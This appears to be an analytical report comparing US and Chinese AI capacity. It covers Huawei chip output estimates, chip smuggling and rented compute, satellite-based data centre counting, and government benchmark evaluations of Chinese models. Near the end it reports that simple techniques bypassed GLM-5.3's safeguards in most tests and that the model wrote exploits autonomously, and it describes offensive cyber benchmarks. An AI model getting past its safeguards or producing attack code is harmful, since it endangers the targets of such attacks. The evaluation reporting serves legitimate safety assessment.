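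Growth at SMIC cannot explain the change since June either. Patel and colleagues expected the company's advanced capacity to grow by a third during 2026. Even if yield had also doubled, output would have risen less than threefold, far short of the fifteenfold increase from 200,000 to 3 million. The rest would have to come from SMIC giving Ascend a much larger share of its wafers, or from officials counting something different.

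Comparing the two systems has a similar weakness. To match an NVL72, which has 72 chips, a CloudMatrix uses 384, more than five times as many, and nearly four times the power. The number of systems also matters. McGuire calculated that even under his high assumptions, Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable ones.

On 12 December David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales, said of China, "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China came at Kessler's budget hearing in July 2026, according to Legis1.

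In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The total counts approvals rather than deliveries, and it includes AMD's chips. But the H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so if all 879,000 were H200s, they would roughly equal the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

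### The request for the evidence

On 12 December 2025 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about the Bloomberg report (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He objected that the comparison with Nvidia's system ignored total computing power, and said the United States held roughly 75 percent of the world's supply. He added that TSMC and Korean companies had made the main parts of the 910C, so its quality showed little about Chinese factories. He thought it "far from clear" that China could make the chip at scale, or at all, with TSMC cut off. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first.

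His point about TSMC is well founded, but it is more relevant to the chip's origins than to output in 2026, because Huawei still had dies in stock and SMIC was expanding.

Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision" by 15 January 2026. Commerce could have given one privately without leaving any public trace. In April 2026 the CIA, the NSA and the State and Energy departments gave two other House committees a classified briefing on how export controls affect competition with China. Afterwards the chairmen said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). That briefing came from different agencies and didn't answer Moolenaar's letter, which had asked Commerce to explain one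 decision.

### Who benefits from a high or a low number

In June 2025 a low estimate suited the Commerce Department because it made the controls look effective. It could also have undercut Kessler's request for money by making Huawei seem harmless, but he countered that impression by warning that China was catching up quickly. By December the administration wanted to sell the H200, and a high estimate made the sale look less risky. This doesn't show that anyone adjusted the official figures to suit policy, but the change alone is weak evidence of progress at Huawei.

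Nvidia benefits from a high estimate because it wants to sell in China. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, told The Wire China that the company's argument is self-defeating, because Huawei would not have needed TSMC if it could make millions of chips in China. Gregory Allen, who supports the controls, thinks Nvidia has damaged its credibility with Congress.

Supporters of the controls usually prefer low numbers. Moolenaar's July letter compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the more than 14 million that American AI companies would deploy in 2025. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million that year, so the 14 million must include other companies' chips or use a different unit. In June 2026 Feith (2026), another supporter, told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year, citing the Institute for Progress. Counting in B300s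 makes Huawei's output look much smaller, because a B300 performs about 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations as an Ascend 950. At that rate, the range equals 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

McGuire helped design the controls and defends them, but his conclusion is more convincing because he tested his case against numbers he considered too favourable to Huawei. SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry and argues for tighter limits on memory. Its high figure for 2025 and low forecast for 2026 both support that position, since foreign parts made the 2025 output possible and the lack of them was expected to end it.

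Huawei has mixed incentives, because it needs customers to believe it can deliver, but impressive figures invite stricter controls. Two days before Kessler testified, Reuters reported that Chinese state media had quoted the company's chief executive as saying the United States exaggerated Huawei's chip achievements. In September, Huawei broke with its usual secrecy and published a three-year chip roadmap.

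### What can be concluded

Because the government has not published its method, nobody outside it can tell whether the June figure was wrong or only narrow in scope. Huawei probably finished between 700,000 and 800,000 Ascends in 2025, most of them with foreign dies and memory. Overlapping estimates support this range, as do the revenue figures and the Wall Street Journal's sources. The number of Ascends with SMIC dies in 2025 is a better measure of what China can do alone, but it remains unknown.

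The December figure now looks less accurate. With the year almost over, public estimates put Huawei's total at about 1.5 million AI chips, half of them a model with slower memory that officials weren't counting. Officials could believe their own forecast and still conclude that Huawei was far behind, because even 3 million 910Cs would have come to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

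Outsiders could check an official figure without learning how the government got it if they knew whether it counts capacity or finished chips, which chip models it covers, and who made the dies and the memory.

Such definitions could matter even more if BIS adopts the proposal in Moolenaar's August letter. BIS would set its limits on chip sales using a yearly intelligence assessment of China's chip industry, made with medium or high confidence. American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best it makes at commercial scale, and China's total computing power could not exceed 10 percent of America's. A low estimate of Huawei's output would leave more room for American sales under the cap, so Nvidia would gain from the kind of estimate it now disputes.

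## Adding up a country's total computing power

Moolenaar's proposal to cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's would require BIS to know China's total. The threat assessment of March 2026 didn't give a figure for it. The public figures come from outside analysts, who count either chips or data centres, and from Beijing, which uses a different unit.

### The sum

Analysts who count chips add up every channel through which a country can get them:

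**total = home-made chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + computing rented abroad − chips retired**

Analysts convert each part to H100-equivalents before adding. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, put China's total at about 2.7 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. In October the Institute for Progress put it at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put rented chips at about 1.2 million, roughly a fifth of the total, which implies about 6 million overall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, implies about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, excluding rented chips.

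| Date | Source | H100-equivalents | Rented part |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | 1.9 million | Not counted |
| April 2026 | ChinaTalk | About 2.7 million | More than a third |
| October 2026 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| November 2026 | ChinaTalk | About 6 million | 1.2 million |

China can't have acquired chips as fast as this table suggests. Without the rented part, the estimates rise from about 1.8 million in April to 4.8 million in November. Huawei's output for all of 2026 is only about 880,000, and Washington had approved the sale of 879,000 American chips by May. Even if all the American chips had arrived, they and Huawei's output would explain little more than half of the rise. The rest must come from differences in method, and ChinaTalk says its November figures come from a new model.

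### Home-made chips and legal imports

Legal imports should be the easiest part to count, because sellers publish accounts and apply for licences. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier export rules and sold almost $18 billion worth to China before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Epoch AI converts that to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The H200 has been harder to count. BIS's January 2026 rule limits exports of the chip to half the volume shipped to American customers, which would allow between 787,000 and 1 million, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had made about 250,000 for China by early March, then reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked imports since, and a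 large number of H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong. A model that counts chips when they leave the factory would include the chips in Hong Kong.

The block greatly affects a forecast by Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. He expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents if a B300 is worth 2.5 H100s, the weight that Epoch AI's figures imply for the similar B200. Grunewald expected about 60 percent of the total to be legally imported H200s and about 25 percent to be Huawei's domestic Ascends. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. Without the H200s, his forecast falls to about 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of his range.

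Retired chips make little difference to the total so far. Nvidia's executives said in February 2026 that even much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out at cloud companies, so owners have good reason to keep old chips running.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power in China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at both points.

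At the export end, Epoch AI listed the cases of suspected diversion in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, and Epoch AI's list includes the missing 50,000. It is far from certain that all of the listed chips reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million got there, though other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

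Epoch AI therefore discounts the list for false or exaggerated allegations. It then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which nobody knows. It uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Choosing 10 percent instead of 80 makes the total eight times as large. The median estimate with this method is 530,000.

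At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. For 2025 Epoch AI assumes 20 to 200 sellers, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, and gets a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

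The two medians are close, but this is weak confirmation because each method's range is so wide. Epoch AI averages the two methods' simulated results, which gives a lower limit of 290,000, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the separate methods. The higher limit is reasonable only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some cases and press reports.

Other estimates are not independent either. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Zakaria extended their work to 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's method for the Chinese end of its estimate. Its total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

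Evidence published since April suggests that the central estimate was not too high. The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters couldn't verify the allegation. If it is true, and most of the chips were H100s or H200s, the known cases add up to about 410,000 H100-equivalents instead of 282,000.

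Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case. Part of the gap may be legal trade that passed through a third port, which the two countries can record differently.

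Investigators can sometimes trace a single machine, but only after someone has found it. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai to a Malaysian buyer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

Whether China would have exceeded Moolenaar's cap depends on which smuggling estimate is used. The United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025, so the cap would have been about 1.6 million. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own production. Adding Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling raises that to 1.5 million, just under the cap, but the median estimate raises it to 1.9 million and the high estimate to 2.8 million.

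### Computing rented abroad

Rented computing is the least certain part of the total, because other companies own the chips and cloud companies don't publish customer lists. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main American cloud companies hold and allows for what American labs rent. Few analysts think China uses anything close to the upper bound.

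Some physical evidence supports estimates near 1 million. Most of the overseas sites that analysts link to Chinese tenants are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to calculate that likely Chinese-tenanted sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The tenants' identities are inferred. For example, DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

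Much less is known about Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The November BIS rule doesn't currently cover American data centres, but it does require a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Their applications should give BIS much better figures than outside analysts have.

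The rule also puts the Institute for Progress forecast for 2027 in doubt. The institute expected rented computing to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That increase accounts for more than 40 percent of the growth in its total.

### Counting data centres

Analysts can also estimate computing power from the buildings that house the chips. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. From satellite pictures, Epoch AI put this power at 170 megawatts (MW) in August 2026. It then used the efficiency of the Ascend 910B and 910C, the chips it thinks Huawei uses there, to estimate the campus's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

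Satellite images also help show whether a building is in use. Spinning fans leave coloured streaks because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 one building had new cooling towers but no water vapour above them, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it. By May the fans were turning and there were cars outside. For another building, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice of a completion filing and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

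Analysts can't tell from a picture of the roof which chips are inside, so they depend on company announcements to decide which chips to assume. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent needs about 2.1 kilowatts. A Blackwell chip and its share of the server use a little under 2 kilowatts and count as about 2.5 H100s, so a 170 MW site full of Blackwells would hold about 230,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as it would at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts each.

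Lists of data centres are also far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compares Epoch AI's dataset of large AI computing clusters with sales figures and finds that it included only 20 to 37 percent of the H100s Nvidia had sold. China had 15 percent of the performance in the dataset and the United States 75 percent. Others have quoted such figures as shares of the world total. For example, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI for the statement that China holds roughly 15 percent of global AI computing power. Epoch AI's later count of chips suggests less than 9 percent at the end of 2025, excluding rented computing power. The two figures are for different dates, but part of the difference probably comes from which clusters get publicity.

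Government tenders can show who is buying and what they want. A Reuters review found that Chinese AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* (2025). The money covers far more than chips, so it can't be converted into computing power. Tenders also reveal some restricted purchases. In 2025 a military medical university in Xi'an advertised for eight H200s. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, which reviewed procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, often inside large mixed orders. This shows that such institutions can get the chips, but 56 is tiny next to Epoch AI's estimate. Tenders may also become less informative, because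 Beijing has told at least some state-funded data centres not to use foreign chips, and buyers who ignore this have a reason not to advertise.

### Hidden data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide from someone who already knows where it is. At Horinger's efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips would need about 210 MW, which the site would have to shed as heat. Finding an unannounced site is a different problem. Horinger began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI used Huawei's own disclosures as well as pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studies two sites that their owners had publicised, one in the United Arab Emirates and the other xAI's Colossus in Tennessee. These studies test how well analysts can follow known construction, but they give little indication of how often analysts would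 miss a secret site.

The chance of finding a hidden data center depends on how the builder conceals it. A government could put the computers inside an existing industrial plant, cool them with river water, or split them among many ordinary buildings, though it is much harder to train one large model on computers spread over many places. Two thousand H100-equivalents of Ascend chips would need only about 4 MW, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. Newer chips would make hiding easier, since 100,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips would need only about 75 MW.

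Public lists of computing sites omit most H100s, even in countries that aren't hiding them, so they can't establish a country's total computing power. A site missing from these lists is much more likely to be unpublicised than deliberately hidden. Intelligence agencies can take more pictures and may have information about electricity use, but they haven't said how many unlisted sites they know of.

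### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100-equivalent understates how useful some chips are because it leaves out how fast a chip moves data. Nvidia's H20 calculates about 15 percent as fast as an H100 but has faster memory, so Chinese companies found it useful for running models. The H20s that China bought, which total 220,000 H100-equivalents, are therefore more useful for this work than that number indicates.

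Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) describes an index, published in November, that measures memory and communication between chips as well as calculations. By that measure, the capacity sold for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the ordinary count of calculations grew 2.6 times. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could have very different capacities if one had older chips.

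*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists weak software and slow memory among the disadvantages of Chinese chips. A lab that moves from Nvidia to Huawei may have to rewrite code, and it gets less computing power from each chip while it does so.

Total computing power also doesn't show how the chips are grouped. Developers need thousands of connected chips to train a leading model, while many dealers in smuggled chips sell a few dozen a month. When ChinaTalk counted only the computing power that China could use to train the most advanced models, the rented share rose from a fifth to a third, because rented chips are in larger clusters.

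Many chips are also idle. A report by China's State Information Centre put processor use on privately held servers below 5 percent, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). That figure covers ordinary processors, but the article also describes AI data centres far from the technology companies that might use them.

Idle chips make it hard to check the total from the demand side. ChinaTalk tried to do so the day after Zakaria's April estimate, in a second article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It estimated how much work China's AI companies do and how many chips they would need for it. The result was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as Zakaria's. The method assumes that chips running models for users are busy 55 percent of the time, and all chips together 20 percent. Changing the use rate by one percentage point changes the total by 186,000. The author knew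 Zakaria's answer beforehand and admits to "much more vibes-based guessing", so the agreement does little to confirm the estimate.

### China's official totals

Beijing publishes its own figures in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations a second. The Bulgarian news report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa, 2026) puts China's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. It also reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each.

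An exaflop total means little without the precision of the calculations, because a chip can do many more calculations a second with short, rough numbers than with long, exact ones. The table shows the September total divided by an H100's speed at three precisions.

| Precision | H100 speed (trillion calculations a second) | 2,592 exaflops in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.3 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2.6 million |
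| 32-bit | 67 | 39 million |

Official Chinese figures have used more than one numerical precision. Tao gives the total for June 2025 as 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision, while Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, gives the national target for 2025 as 300 exaflops at 32-bit. The 246 exaflops that CAICT reported for June 2024 is probably a 32-bit figure, since it also includes ordinary computing. If so, the apparent threefold rise from 246 to 788 comes partly from the change of unit.

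Supercomputer rankings use yet another precision, 64-bit. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's official total of 1,882 exaflops, published in April, with the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The official total is more than 6,000 times the list's total for China. Measured by the Top500 standard, the official total would be between 120 and 230 exaflops. Most of the remaining difference comes from computers that aren't on the list.

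At 16-bit precision, the September total equals about 2.6 million H100s, fairly close to what outside analysts have estimated for chips inside China. The growth fits outside estimates less well. China's total rose by about 1,540 exaflops in a year, equal to nearly 1.6 million H100s and about twice what Grunewald expected China to acquire in all of 2026. The September total had also passed the 2,576.5 exaflops that the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected for all of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China may have acquired more chips than Grunewald expected, or switched on ones it had bought earlier. Local officials may also have reported capacity that isn't yet working, since Beijing wants the number to rise.

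## Testing the rival's AI models

Computing power is only an indirect sign of how good a country's models are, so governments also test the models themselves. This is fairly easy because most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, downloads the files from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and runs them on servers it rents, so the Chinese company never sees the test questions and can't supply a special version for the test.

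### From test scores to a lag in months

CAISI gives each model a set of benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with answers that a computer or another model can check. Each benchmark produces a percentage. CAISI combines the percentages using Item Response Theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students (here, the models) and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. A question counts as hard if strong models miss it, and a model counts as strong if it gets hard questions right.

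CAISI (2026) explained the method in its evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from DeepSeek, published on 1 May 2026. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between two numbers:

**chance of success = σ(model ability − task difficulty)**

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. CAISI publishes ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, which leaves:

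**ratio of the two models' odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)**

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 percent of the time, its odds are 9 to 1 and DeepSeek's are about 0.64 to 1, or a 39 percent chance of success. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed only 7 percent of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves 99 percent of the time, DeepSeek would succeed 88 percent of the time, so the two differ little on easy tasks.

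CAISI estimates the lag in months by finding an American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a trend line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

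Random error has little effect on this result. The 95 percent margin of error on DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way. The best American score rose from roughly 800 to 1260 in eight months, an average of 58 points a month, so 28 points corresponds to about two weeks of progress.

A bigger problem is that people read the lag as a forecast of how long DeepSeek will need to reach GPT-5.5's level, when it only measures how long ago American models were at DeepSeek's level. Progress was uneven over those eight months. The American company Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scored 999, in February 2026. American models gained about 33 points a month in the six months before that release and 130 a month in the two months after. DeepSeek would need 14 months to gain the 460 points between it and GPT-5.5 at the slower pace and three and a half months at the faster one.

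The method also assumes that a single number can describe how good a model is at everything. CAISI weights each field equally, and each benchmark equally within its field, so the overall lag it estimates depends on which fields it tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on the questions. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

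| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
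| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall ability | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek scores close to GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. On the other three, the two held-out benchmarks and the cyber benchmark, it is more than 30 percentage points behind. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a sample of the tasks.

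DeepSeek's own technical report has very different results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tasks. CAISI's choice is more trustworthy in one respect, because it committed to its list before seeing any results, while a company writing about its own product can leave out the tests that went badly.

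However, outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private to stop the questions from leaking. Anyone who doubts the eight-month figure can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but has to trust CAISI, a US agency, on PortBench, which is one of the three benchmarks that matter most.

A lag in months also doesn't account for price. On five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. For work that needs millions of runs, a rival might prefer a much cheaper model that is eight months behind.

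### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That implies a lag of six months overall and four months in cyber. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two newer Anthropic models, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6.

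CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months to six in ten weeks, but some of that fall probably comes from a change in the tests. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas, and add ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attack code against flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks that appear in both reports. On the eighth, the cyber benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro scored 32.

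Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and a joint test by the British and American institutes followed a week later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers cyber skills only and gives no lag in months. The institutes used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench.** Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most severe result on this benchmark is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the strongest cyber models managed it in 20 on average.
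- **The Last Ones.** This is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six and seven out of ten for the two best American models.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in July, but it is little help in predicting how the model would do against a well-defended target.

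Z.ai's next model narrowed the cyber gap. The company wrote in *GLM-5.3*, the description it published with the model, that the new version used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled that model's results on exploitation benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and also found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to a 2026 news report by 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

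Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model with that ability, and released it only to selected organisations. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its comparison puts one of its most valuable products level with a free one.

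In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP concluded from this that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity "no longer holds". The evidence supports a lead of four or five months in that field, but CAISI's finding alone does not, because it ranked GLM-5.3 only among open-weight models.

### Other measures of the gap

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

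On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model seven months older that had not been among the best at cyber tasks even when new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months, outside the headline range. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

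Epoch AI combines many public benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison across dozens of tests described in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, even as commentators kept describing China as catching up.

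Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scores them on an index but doesn't estimate how many months one trails another. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Kimi K3's fall in the ranking over the summer doesn't mean that Chinese models got worse, because several American companies can each release a new model within a few weeks and push a Chinese one down.

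The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the yearly AI Index, took a more favourable view of China in 2026. According to The Korea Times's summary, China appeared to be erasing the American lead.

| Who measured | Chinese model | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
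| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | General | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | General | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

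Estimates of the lag vary in large part because they use different tasks. Chinese models are close to American ones on mathematics and science questions with short answers, but further behind on long tasks that require a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. A test suite with more long tasks therefore gives a longer estimated lag.

Easy benchmarks also make the gap look smaller over time. Once every good model scores above 90 percent, the leader has few points left to gain, so the difference in scores shrinks even if one model is still much better. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most three points behind GPT-5.5. China can therefore appear to catch up when the gap is measured in percentage points, even if the gap in months is steady.

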